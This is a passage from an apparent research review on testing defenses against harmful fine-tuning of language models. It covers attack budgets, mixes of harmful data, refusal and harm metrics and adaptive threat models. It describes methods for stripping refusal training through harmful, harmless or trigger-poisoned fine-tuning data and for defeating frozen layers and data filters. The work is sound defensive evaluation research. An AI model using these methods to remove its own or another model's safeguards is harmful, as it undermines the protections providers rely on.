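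Other studies don't isolate the effect of the optimizer. Tamirisa and colleagues varied it among their adversaries along with the learning rate, schedule and batch size, but their main figure is an average over all the adversaries. Zloczower and colleagues used AdamW throughout. Defenders can also choose an optimizer when they simulate attacks. The original TAR code simulates attacks of 64 AdamW steps, while another team's version, which Hossain and colleagues also tested, simulates a single step of plain gradient descent. The two versions may therefore prepare a model for quite different attackers.

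The choice of optimizer should matter for SafeGrad, a localized anchor, because AdamW's rescaling can restore some of the conflict with safety that SafeGrad removes from each gradient. How much this affects refusal is an open question.

### How long is a long attack?

The number of fine-tuning steps varies widely across published tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collected the largest attack budgets from ten earlier papers that tried to recover dual-use biology knowledge by fine-tuning models with at least a billion parameters. The longest attacks in those papers ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and four of the ten papers ran no attack longer than 20 steps.

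The amount of training in each step depends on the batch size and the learning rate. The 3,000-step attack used one example per step, so the model saw at most 3,000 examples, counting repeats. The entry for TAR lists a maximum of 500 steps and a maximum batch size of 128. If both applied to the same attack, the model saw 64,000 examples. Qi and colleagues also reach 64,000, with 1,000 steps and batches of 64. The 3,000-step attack would therefore rank first by steps but well behind the other two by examples. Learning rate matters too, since a thousand steps at a very low rate may change the model less than fifty at a high one.

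O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology from their training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. These models resisted the attack much better than models with defenses added after training, which is plausible because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But when the researchers tested small models that others had trained on text without toxic or harmful passages, this filtering made little difference to whether fine-tuning could make the models comply with harmful requests.

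Even the 10,000-step attack used only one learning rate, 0.00002, for two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs on each model. In a related experiment, O'Brien and colleagues noticed that a warm-up made the attacks more stable and slightly more successful, so running an attack for many steps does not replace a search over the other settings.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended checking whether an attack has run long enough by plotting its success against the number of steps and confirming that doubling the steps no longer helps. Their advice concerned attacks that alter a model's inputs, but Zloczower and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning by measuring each model repeatedly during training. If harmfulness is still rising when the experiment ends, the final score reflects the number of training steps more than the strength of the defense.

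The attack budgets used to test localized anchors look uneven by this standard. Lee and colleagues defeated layer freezing with a standard attack on only a hundred examples, and the result held across three seeds on all six models, so a hyperparameter search could have added little. The durability of the anchors that survived is still an open question. Lu and colleagues attacked SBR, their penalty on the last hidden state, for up to 50 epochs, or roughly 1,600 steps, which is longer than most of the attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* comparison. But their standard learning rate was 0.00001, the lowest of the three that Zloczower and colleagues tried and a hundredth of the highest that the TamperBench search allows.

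Whether a faster attack on SBR would be realistic depends on who sets the learning rate. A provider that enforces the penalty can also cap the rate, fix the schedule and limit the number of epochs. OpenAI, for example, let customers of GPT-3.5 Turbo choose only the number of epochs. With such limits, a test of the anchor would need to cover only the settings that customers can choose. A service such as Tinker leaves far more of these choices to its users, so an anchor there would have to withstand a much wider range of settings.

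## Changing the amount and mix of harmful data

A provider can set the learning rate and the number of epochs, but customers supply the training data. Tests of an anchor therefore need to cover different amounts and mixtures of harmful examples. Published tests often change several properties of the data at once, which makes it hard to tell what an anchor has withstood.

### Number, share and repetition

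If a dataset has N examples and a share f of them is harmful, the number of harmful examples is n. Over E epochs, the model trains on each of them E times:

$$n=fN,\qquad \text{harmful exposures}=nE$$

Papers often emphasize f, which they call the poison ratio. The table shows calculated values of all three quantities for some of Lee and colleagues' tests of layer freezing and some of Lu and colleagues' tests of SBR, the penalty on the last hidden state.

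| Test | Total examples | Harmful examples | Share | Epochs | Harmful exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, smallest attack | 5 | 5 | 100% | 3 | 15 |
| Freezing, mildest mixture | 100 | 5 | 5% | 3 | 15 |
| Freezing, main attack | 100 | 100 | 100% | 3 | 300 |
| SBR, lowest share | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20 | 1,000 |
| SBR, highest share | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 20 | 6,000 |

Two of these attacks use 5% harmful data, but one involves 15 harmful exposures and the other 1,000. The number of exposures doesn't fully measure an attack's strength either, since Lee and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher.

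When Lu and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples from 5% to 30%, they kept the total number of examples and epochs constant, so the number of harmful examples and the number of exposures to them also rose sixfold. *GradShield* (2026), which describes a method for filtering harmful examples out of training data, likewise used 1,000 examples throughout while raising the share from 10% to 90%. Such tests can't show which of the three quantities matters.

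The best evidence that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data comes from research on backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended with trigger words. Success depended mainly on the number of triggered examples, and raising the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Each run lasted one epoch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the number of exposures. The training data also contained one refusal for every triggered example, which plain harmful fine-tuning data does not.

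Lee and colleagues found that diluting the harmful data did not preserve refusal in an undefended model. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples mixed with up to 800 ordinary ones, it refused at most 1% of harmful requests. However, the ordinary examples had answers written in the style of letters, and training on that style alone also reduced refusal.

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the second model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They suggest that the model learns from the contrast between the two sets of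 lists that the name matters. In a test closer to safety, mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a trigger prompt from 7% to 16%.

This explanation doesn't apply directly to plain harmful fine-tuning, which has no trigger. It matters for backdoor tests like the one Lu and colleagues ran on SBR, because testing only one share may miss the share at which the backdoor is strongest.

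### Freezing layers against a few harmful examples

Lee and colleagues' freeze failed on all six models at a hundred harmful examples, but it did much better with fewer. They chose the smaller amounts separately for each model, because some models need more examples than others before even an unrestricted attack works. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests. As before, the matched freeze covers the same number of layers at the top of the model.

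| Model | Harmful examples | Before attack | Attack | Attack with freeze | Attack with matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

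On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the located layers kept refusal close to its original level, and the matched freeze did far worse. Freezing the located layers only partly protected Tulu and Qwen, and on Qwen the results with the two freezes overlap slightly. On Yi, the matched freeze also blocked the attack, so the result is not evidence that the located layers are special, though either freeze would have protected a provider.

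The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, kept refusing after unrestricted attacks with five and ten examples, so there was no successful attack for a freeze to prevent. But in a separate set of runs, ten examples removed its refusals all three times. Near the minimum number of examples needed, an attack's success seems to depend considerably on chance, so three runs per setting is a small sample.

On Llama, the freeze still held at ten examples but had failed by twenty-five. Attacks with more examples also train for longer. With a batch size of four and three epochs, five examples give about six gradient steps, twenty-five give about 21, and a hundred give 75. The freeze may therefore have held partly because the training was short. Lee and colleagues did not test whether repeating five examples for many more epochs would defeat it, but repetition did weaken their other defense, which removes the update's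 two largest directions.

The number of harmful examples also affects where the damage appears. In Lee and colleagues' runs for choosing the freeze boundaries, the transition depth on Llama was around layer 12 after five examples and around layer 17 after a hundred. On all six models, it was deeper at a hundred examples than at the smallest number that worked. They froze everything up to the deeper point, so the frozen region probably extended well past the damage when there were few examples. A defender who located refusal using only a small attack might set the boundary too low for a larger one.

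### A little harmful data in an ordinary dataset

A provider is more likely to receive a useful dataset with some harmful examples than a purely harmful one. Lee and colleagues simulated this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. In the table, "unsafe" is the share of responses to harmful requests that Llama-Guard rated unsafe. Task loss is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers for new examples of the ordinary task.

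| Harmful share | Frozen layers | Refusal | Unsafe | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 92–96% | 4–5% | 1.94 |
| 5% | None | 0–10% | 78–94% | 1.44–1.53 |
| 5% | 0–17 | 74–92% | 8–16% | 1.52–1.56 |
| 5% | Matched | 2–6% | 80–90% | 1.35–1.37 |
| 15% | None | 0–2% | 82–98% | 1.46–1.49 |
| 15% | 0–17 | 8–14% | 42–66% | 1.54 |
| 15% | Matched | 0–2% | 68–96% | 1.35–1.36 |
| 35% | None | 0–2% | 98–100% | 1.44–1.45 |
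| 35% | 0–17 | 0–4% | 64–86% | 1.53–1.55 |
| 35% | Matched | 0–2% | 88–98% | 1.34–1.36 |

With 5% harmful data, the freeze preserved most refusals, and the model still achieved 80% to 90% of the task improvement it made without the freeze. At 15%, the freeze prevented almost none of the loss of refusals. Task loss with the freeze was almost the same at all three shares of harmful data, so a provider who checked only performance on the customer's task would not notice that refusal had disappeared.

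The 5% mixture contains five harmful examples, the same number as the smallest purely harmful attack. With the freeze, refusal was 74–92% for the mixture and 91–96% for the purely harmful attack, even though the harmful share differed by a factor of twenty. This is consistent with the number of harmful examples mattering more than their share. The ordinary examples may explain the lower refusal for the mixture, since ordinary training also erodes refusal. Mixing also spreads the five harmful examples over more batches, so up to 15 gradient steps include a harmful example, compared with about six in the purely harmful attack.

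Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze protects customers whose data happen to be a few percent harmful, but doesn't protect against anyone who chooses the percentage. A customer who includes harmful examples by accident has no reason to add more, while an attacker who finds that five are too few can upload fifteen or a hundred at almost no extra cost. Qi and colleagues, who re-evaluated RepNoise and TAR, similarly distinguish average-case safety, which concerns users who might remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns any adversary who wants to remove it.

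Even the claim about accidents probably depends on the size of the dataset. If each example has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, fewer than one in a thousand datasets of 100 examples would contain 15 or more harmful ones, but a dataset of 1,000 would typically contain about 50. If the number of harmful examples matters rather than their share, the freeze would fail on the larger dataset at the same accidental rate. Lee and colleagues tested mixtures with the freeze only at 100 examples, so it is unknown whether this would happen.

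A provider could filter the data first and rely on freezing for whatever the filter missed. When 90% of the data was harmful, *GradShield* reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 25%. If a large amount of harmful data got in by accident, a filter might remove enough of it for freezing to work. A determined attacker, though, would look for harmful examples that the filter misses.

### Attacking with harmless data

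Harmless data can undo both ordinary safety training and TAR. To suppress weapons-related biology knowledge, TAR's developers used a forget set, which contained text the model was supposed to lose knowledge of, and a retain set, which contained text on which it was supposed to keep performing normally.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model only on the retain set, with the same 100-step warm-up and other settings that had worked with the forget set. In 1,000 steps with batches of 64, the model went through the 42,426 examples about one and a half times. The fine-tuning largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, both with the original TAR code and with Qi and colleagues' own code.

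They argue that if TAR had removed the knowledge, training on text without it could not have brought it back. It seems more likely that TAR disrupted the model's ability to use its knowledge and that further training repaired this. The retain set may have contained some relevant biology, as the data behind the first TAR model did, but that probably doesn't explain the recovery. With some settings and seeds, training on the retain set also restored accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and biology text is unlikely to have taught the model about cybersecurity.

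TAR's original evaluation was unlikely to reveal this weakness because 20 of its 28 simulated adversaries trained on the same biology dataset. TAR's objective penalizes recovery of the removed knowledge when an attack trains on the forget set, but not when it trains on other data. Developers who fit a defense to one dataset and then test it mostly on that dataset may therefore be measuring mainly how well it blocks learning from those texts.

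RepNoise had a similar problem. Qi and colleagues trained the defended model on 100 harmless examples for 25 epochs, and it regained much of its ability to answer harmful questions. They tried two datasets, one that taught the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent" and one selected from Alpaca. RepNoise's developers had acknowledged that it might work only for data like its training data. About three quarters of the questions in their original test set also appeared in the data they used to train and attack the model. When Qi and colleagues removed this overlap, harmful fine-tuning still worked about as well on the defended model as on the undefended one.

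Neither TAR nor RepNoise is a localized anchor. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attack that uses harmless data and is more relevant to anchors because it changes refusal directly. The attack selects harmless requests that a safety-trained model tends to refuse, then trains the model to answer them. This made three models comply more often with harmful requests on three benchmarks. The effect appeared only when the trained answer differed enough from the model's initial refusal and the model could not learn the change through a superficial shortcut.

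If dose is measured by counting harmful examples, this attack has a dose of zero. Layer freezing might not stop it, since the layers above the boundary could still learn to comply. SBR might do better because its penalty applies to harmful anchor prompts regardless of what the customer's data contain. No published work tests either defense against this attack.

### Gaps in the data tested against anchors

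Lee and colleagues never used more than a hundred harmful training examples, all from PKU-SafeRLHF, but they measured refusal on requests from other datasets. Lu and colleagues took the attack data, the test requests and SBR's anchor prompts from non-overlapping parts of BeaverTails, which probably still resemble one another in topic and wording. A harder test would take the anchors from one dataset and the attack from another.

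AsFT, which penalizes movement away from the alignment direction, has been tested in more varied ways. Yang and colleagues tested it with several harmful datasets, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raised the harmful share of the data from 5% to 50% on Qwen-3.5-4B. Over that range, the harm remaining under AsFT and Safe LoRA stayed roughly constant but was higher than under the paper's own method.

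All of Lee and colleagues' attacks also trained the model to reproduce given responses. An attacker could instead use reinforcement learning to reward compliance, or train the model to prefer compliant responses to refusals. Frozen layers would stay frozen, but the other layers might change differently. For anchors that add a penalty, the penalty's strength relative to the task depends on the size of the task's gradients, so a λ that works against one objective may be too small against another. An attacker can choose the training objective on Tinker, but not on services that accept only prompts and responses.

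## Measuring whether an attack succeeded

The same attack can look like a success or a failure depending on what researchers measure afterwards. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests a model declines. A harmfulness score rates the content of the model's responses to those requests. A capability score is the model's accuracy on ordinary tests. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it declines.

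### Refusals and harmful content

Lee and colleagues measured refusal by searching the first 400 characters of each response for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". To exclude gibberish, they also required a perplexity below 50 under the original model, meaning that model did not assign the text a very low probability. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses refusals with unusual wording and can count a response as a refusal when it apologizes and then complies.

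Llama-Guard also labeled the responses as safe or unsafe, and its labels disagreed with the refusal-phrase check on 9,653 of 91,090 responses. In 8,917 of these cases, Llama-Guard rated the response safe although it contained no refusal phrase. In the other 736, it rated the response unsafe although it contained one. Treating every safe response as a refusal would therefore overstate the refusal rate.

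Freezing the located layers made it much more common for a response to contain no refusal phrase but still be rated safe by Llama-Guard. After the unrestricted attack with a hundred harmful examples, this happened in 131 of 1,800 responses (7%). With the layers frozen, it happened in 535 (30%). Only one of the 535 was gibberish, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when Lee and colleagues asked the Llama model with frozen layers to teach people to bully others online, it repeated the topic as a question and recommended kindness.

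The table shows how this varied between models. "Safe non-refusals" are responses that Llama-Guard rated safe and that contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Unsafe, attack | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, matched freeze | Safe non-refusals, attack | Safe non-refusals, freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% | 4% | 9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% | 6% | 32% |
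| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% | 11% | 38% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% | 8% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% | 5% | 25% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% | 10% | 21% |

The freeze failed completely on all six models when judged by refusals, but when judged by content it gave OLMo-2-13B considerable protection and Llama almost none. The matched freeze left the unsafe rate mostly unchanged, so the position of the frozen layers mattered for content but not for refusal. Such partial protection may not stop an attacker for long. Lee and colleagues generated one response to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, but an attacker could reword the request or sample several responses.

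The difference between the measures is larger still for attacks through the top four layers. On Qwen, these attacks reduced the refusal rate to between 1% and 3%, but Llama-Guard rated at most 2% of the responses unsafe, so the attacker gained very little.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, also found that the best defense depended on the measure. After harmful fine-tuning, a combination of Vaccine and Booster had the lowest score for harmful content, while a version with only Booster's mechanism had the highest refusal rate, 50% (five of ten prompts). But they ran each defense only once and tested it on only those ten prompts.

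### Disagreement between harm classifiers

Measuring content requires deciding what counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluation methods to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG, a jailbreak that automatically searches for text to add to a harmful request. One of the researchers also labeled every response by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The table compares four of the methods with those labels.

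| Method | Successes missed | Responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories and reviews. Errors also contribute, since it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. These disagreements affected which model looked safer. Llama-2 had a higher attack success rate than Llama-3 according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that could be due to chance), but a lower one according to OpenAI Moderation (3.5% against 7.7%). The hand labels showed little difference between the two models.

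The choice of method mattered less for a stronger attack. Under all eight methods, deleting the refusal direction had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. The choice of classifier is therefore unlikely to explain a rise in the unsafe rate from zero to 90%, but it could easily determine whether a small improvement looks real. Llama Guard missed few unsafe responses, which makes its "safe" labels in the freezing experiments more believable, though fine-tuned models may produce kinds of response that this test did not include.

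Researchers can check a classifier against human labels on their own data. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people labeled 300 responses without seeing the verdicts of the language model that served as judge. The judge had counted five responses as successful attacks even though both people considered them safe, and it made no errors in the other direction. A judge with this bias makes a defense look slightly worse than it is.

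A graded score preserves more information than a yes-or-no label. The version of StrongREJECT that Zloczower and colleagues used assigns a probability p(g) to each grade g from 1 to 5 and calculates

$$\text{score}=\sum_{g=1}^{5}p(g)\,\frac{g-1}{4}$$

so that 0 is useless to the attacker and 1 is fully useful. They then averaged the scores over all prompts. An average of 0.5 could mean that half of the responses were fully useful and half were refusals, or that every response was mediocre, and these are quite different risks. Converting grades back into successes and failures requires a cutoff, which can matter a great deal. With one judge that graded responses from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted grades of 3 and above, but only 1.3% when they counted just the 5s.

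### Harmful but less capable

StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing responses, but a model can produce these even when it gets the subject wrong. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result without limiting capability loss, one attack on Qwen3-8B raised the model's harmfulness while its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only attacks that reduced the model's accuracy by no more than a tenth.

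Two of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, both at the highest learning rate, show why judging an attack requires measuring capability as well as harmfulness. On Zephyr defended with CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker got a much more harmful model that kept most of its general ability. On Qwen3 defended with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, still higher than at release. But capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would score on questions with four options, so the model would be of little use to anyone.

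Any limit on lost capability is somewhat arbitrary. The CTRAP run lost about 13% of its starting capability, so it would narrowly fail a 10% limit, but an attacker would probably be satisfied with the result. The starting point also matters. Hossain and colleagues measured the loss from the defended model, but two of their defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, had already reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%. An attacker could stay within the limit on such a model and still end up with a very weak one.

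### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate. Lee and colleagues came closest to this when they repaired Qwen2.5-14B by adding the refusal direction back, after which the model refused 98% of harmful prompts but also 66% of harmless ones. The difference between these rates reflects how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It was 32 points for the repaired model and 99 for the original.

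The other repair, which removes the two largest directions from the weight update, did much better on this test. In twelve runs on three models, the repaired models refused 94% of harmful requests and less than 1% of harmless ones, compared with 95.5% and 3.5% for the original models.

Over-refusal is also misleading by itself. In the same twelve runs, it was zero between the attack and the repair because the models were refusing almost nothing. It also doesn't count harmless questions that a model tries to answer but gets badly wrong.

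### What the tests of TAR missed

Qi and colleagues re-evaluated TAR, the defense meant to suppress weapons-related biology knowledge, and wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?" The second version of the defended model often answered them with nonsense. The researchers measured this by the perplexity of the responses under GPT-2, an older language model. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first version of TAR and 16.4 for the second.

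They also ran a wider range of tests than TAR's developers had. In the table, higher numbers are better in the first three rows. The last two rows give the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so lower is better.

| Test | No defense | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
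| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model can do fairly well on it without being able to write a coherent paragraph. The mathematics and programming tests require written solutions, and TAR's performance collapsed on them. The defended models also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, possibly because training them to suppress biology knowledge had weakened their original refusal training.

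The format of the prompt also affected the score. TAR's developers gave the model each biosecurity question as plain text and compared the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. The first version of TAR scored about 25%, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that Llama-3 was trained to expect. The model then tended to answer in sentences, so they had GPT-4o or a person work out which option it had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning, so the original test had overestimated how much knowledge TAR had removed. The second version of TAR did not have this weakness.

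Capability scores could have the same problem. Zloczower and colleagues also compared the probabilities of answer letters, so a model that had learned to answer everything in prose might score badly even if it had lost little knowledge. Hossain and colleagues attributed eight points of TAR's 27-point drop on MMLU-Pro to answers in the wrong format.

### Summarizing many results

Even with good measures, researchers have to summarize results across seeds, settings and stages of training. The simplest summary is the score at the end of the attack, but the model may have been more dangerous earlier. In the VAA run on Qwen3, for example, the peak came before the end, and an attacker could have stopped there.

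An average over seeds describes what to expect from a single run. When Lee and colleagues tested their two-direction repair on Llama after five epochs with the wider adapter, refusal averaged 41% over three seeds but ranged from 26% to 66%. The worst result is more relevant to security, but it tends to get worse as researchers add runs, so it is hard to interpret unless they also report the number of runs.

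The worst case of a search over settings has the same property. It can also hide differences in how easily attacks succeed, so Hossain and colleagues also report an average over the different malicious attacks, using the best settings found for each. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84, while their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. An attacker who picks the best method does almost equally well on both models, but one who knows only some of the methods may do worse on Qwen3-4B.

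A curve of harmfulness and capability over training shows when a defense fails and what the attacker loses along the way. But curves are hard to rank when they cross. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce them to one number, the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Here t is the training step and T is the length of the attack, 500 steps in their experiments. Safety is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They measure both every 100 steps and multiply them before integrating, so that a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. Their published values are all below 0.4, so they evidently divided the integral by the number of steps.

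Suppose three models each start with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.6, for a product of 0.54. Each ends with a product of 0.09, but for different reasons. The last column gives the integral divided by 500, using linear interpolation between measurements.

| What happens | Final safety | Final capability | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fails between steps 400 and 500 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.495 |
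| Safety fails in the first 100 steps | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.135 |
| Capability fails in the first 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.135 |

For the model that fails late, the calculation is (400 × 0.54 + 100 × 0.315) / 500, where 0.315 is the average product over the last 100 steps. The final product is the same for all three models, but the integral is much higher for the model that fails late than for the one that fails early.

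However, the integral gives the same score to a model that becomes dangerous and a model that becomes useless. Dahlgren and Muhamed penalize both deliberately, because they define tamper resistance as preserving both safety and capability. Zloczower and colleagues would count lost capability as a success for the defense, since the attacker gets nothing useful. Publishing separate safety and capability curves lets readers apply either standard.

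TAR had the lowest integral of the 11 models in *TamperTest*. Its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of about 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, so TAR got fewer answers right than guessing would on both kinds of test. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, which the formula counts as safe on the biosecurity questions.

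The integral also depends on how much a model had learned before the attack. A model that never learned much biology would score well on safety even if it didn't resist the attack, and Phi-3-mini, which has no special defense, ranked first with 0.358. Among the larger Llama models, one defended by training against disturbed hidden states scored 0.321, and an undefended model from a later release scored 0.316. Reducing the attack's batch size from 8 to 4 changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models, so the ranking isn't evidence that the defense helped.

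## What a fair adaptive threat model must include

A durability measurement is only as informative as the attack used in the test. Most rules for choosing that attack come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

### Lessons from adversarial examples

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set. One defense randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues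 averaged the gradient over many random resizings, and accuracy fell to zero. The other two defenses, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, performed as well as their designers had claimed.

A threat model states the conditions under which a defense is supposed to work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a security claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defense is complete, uses knowledge of it, and is restricted only by the threat model.

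By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defenses tested them with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got around all thirteen defenses they studied. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

Other designers had tested their defenses with attacks too complicated to work. One defense accepted an image only if random noise left the classifier's label unchanged but a small deliberate change could still alter it. Its designers attacked it using a loss with four competing terms. Tramèr and colleagues made an altered image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then blended it with the original until it passed both checks. On a standard set of small images, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero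 without triggering the detector. They recommend keeping attacks as simple as possible, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail.

### What changes with fine-tuning

Carlini and colleagues observe that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, and the same is true of gradient steps when fine-tuning a downloaded model. Zloczower and colleagues add that the developer has to commit to a defense before release, while the attacker chooses the training budget afterwards.

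The limits on the attacker are harder to define. Image researchers commonly let an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person. Fine-tuning has no equivalent limit. Distance from the original weights is a poor substitute, since Lu and colleagues found that a model could become harmful without moving any further from them. The attacker's main constraint is that the model must still be useful after the attack.

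Image researchers can test an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change the image. The attack should then always succeed, so one that fails must be faulty. This check is less reliable for fine-tuning attacks, because fine-tuning without limits may wreck the model. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking a similar model without the defense, which works in both fields.

Athalye and colleagues suggest trying several attacks on each image and counting only the most successful one. An attacker who fine-tunes a model usually wants it to comply with every request, so a tester would normally compare whole fine-tuning runs. But an attacker could keep several fine-tuned models and send each request to all of them. To measure that risk, a tester would have to score each request by the most harmful response from any run.

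### The parts of the threat model

A threat model for an anchor has to specify who runs the training, because this determines which limits can be enforced. A provider that runs the training may be able to freeze the anchor, but it can enforce a maximum of ten harmful examples only as reliably as its filter recognizes them. When the weights are released, every limit is an assumption about what attackers will choose to do or can afford.

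The attacker should normally know how the anchor works. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The location of a frozen region is a bad secret by this standard because it depends on the model. The provider can't simply choose another location after a leak, and anyone with the same public model can search for it. SBR, the penalty on the last hidden state, uses anchor prompts, which are a better candidate because a provider could draw new ones for every fine-tuning job. A fair test would then give the attacker the method and the kind of prompts it uses, but not the particular prompts.

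A fair threat model must let the attacker train every parameter in the model, including the input and output token embeddings. Lee and colleagues kept both sets of embeddings fixed in their full fine-tuning experiments. This makes little difference to their conclusion, since the attacks succeeded anyway, but it would matter in a test of SBR. The threat model should also state whether the attacker can do anything besides training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* shows experimentally that safeguards hardened against fine-tuning can also fail without any training, so a fine-tuning test bounds only part of the risk.

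The threat model should state the attacker's data and compute budget as the number of harmful examples, total examples, epochs and runs allowed. If the provider enforces a maximum, the test can stop there. Otherwise, the tester should keep increasing the budget until doubling it no longer helps the attacker.

A search over training settings is now easy to run. The toolkit that Hossain and colleagues released can start one with a single command, and its documentation includes a 50-trial example. The tester should search equally thoroughly on the undefended model and on any matched control, since otherwise the comparison partly measures differences in search effort. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defense. AutoAttack, the best automatic tool at the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied. On two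 of those four, it succeeded only partially, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

Finally, the threat model must specify how much capability the attacked model has to keep, measured on named tests and relative to a named starting model. This requirement can determine whether a defense that aims to leave the attacker with a useless model counts as successful.

### Lee and colleagues' five checks

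Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defense based on localization: tell the attacker about the defense, report the range over which it holds, test it on harmless requests, compare it with a matched control, and give the defender a way to see when it has failed. Each check responds to a failure in their own experiments.

Telling the attacker how the defense works exposes defenses that depend on secrecy, but the attacker may still use the information poorly. Only one of Lee and colleagues' two informed attacks defeated the repair that removes an update's two largest directions. A team that tried only the other attack could have truthfully said that its attacker knew how the defense worked. The designers of most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke could have said the same.

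Reporting a range prevents a researcher from presenting one favorable dose as the whole result. But Lee and colleagues measured the range for the Llama freeze with three epochs and one learning rate, and it could be narrower with other settings. A range along one dimension is also weak evidence about combinations of changes.

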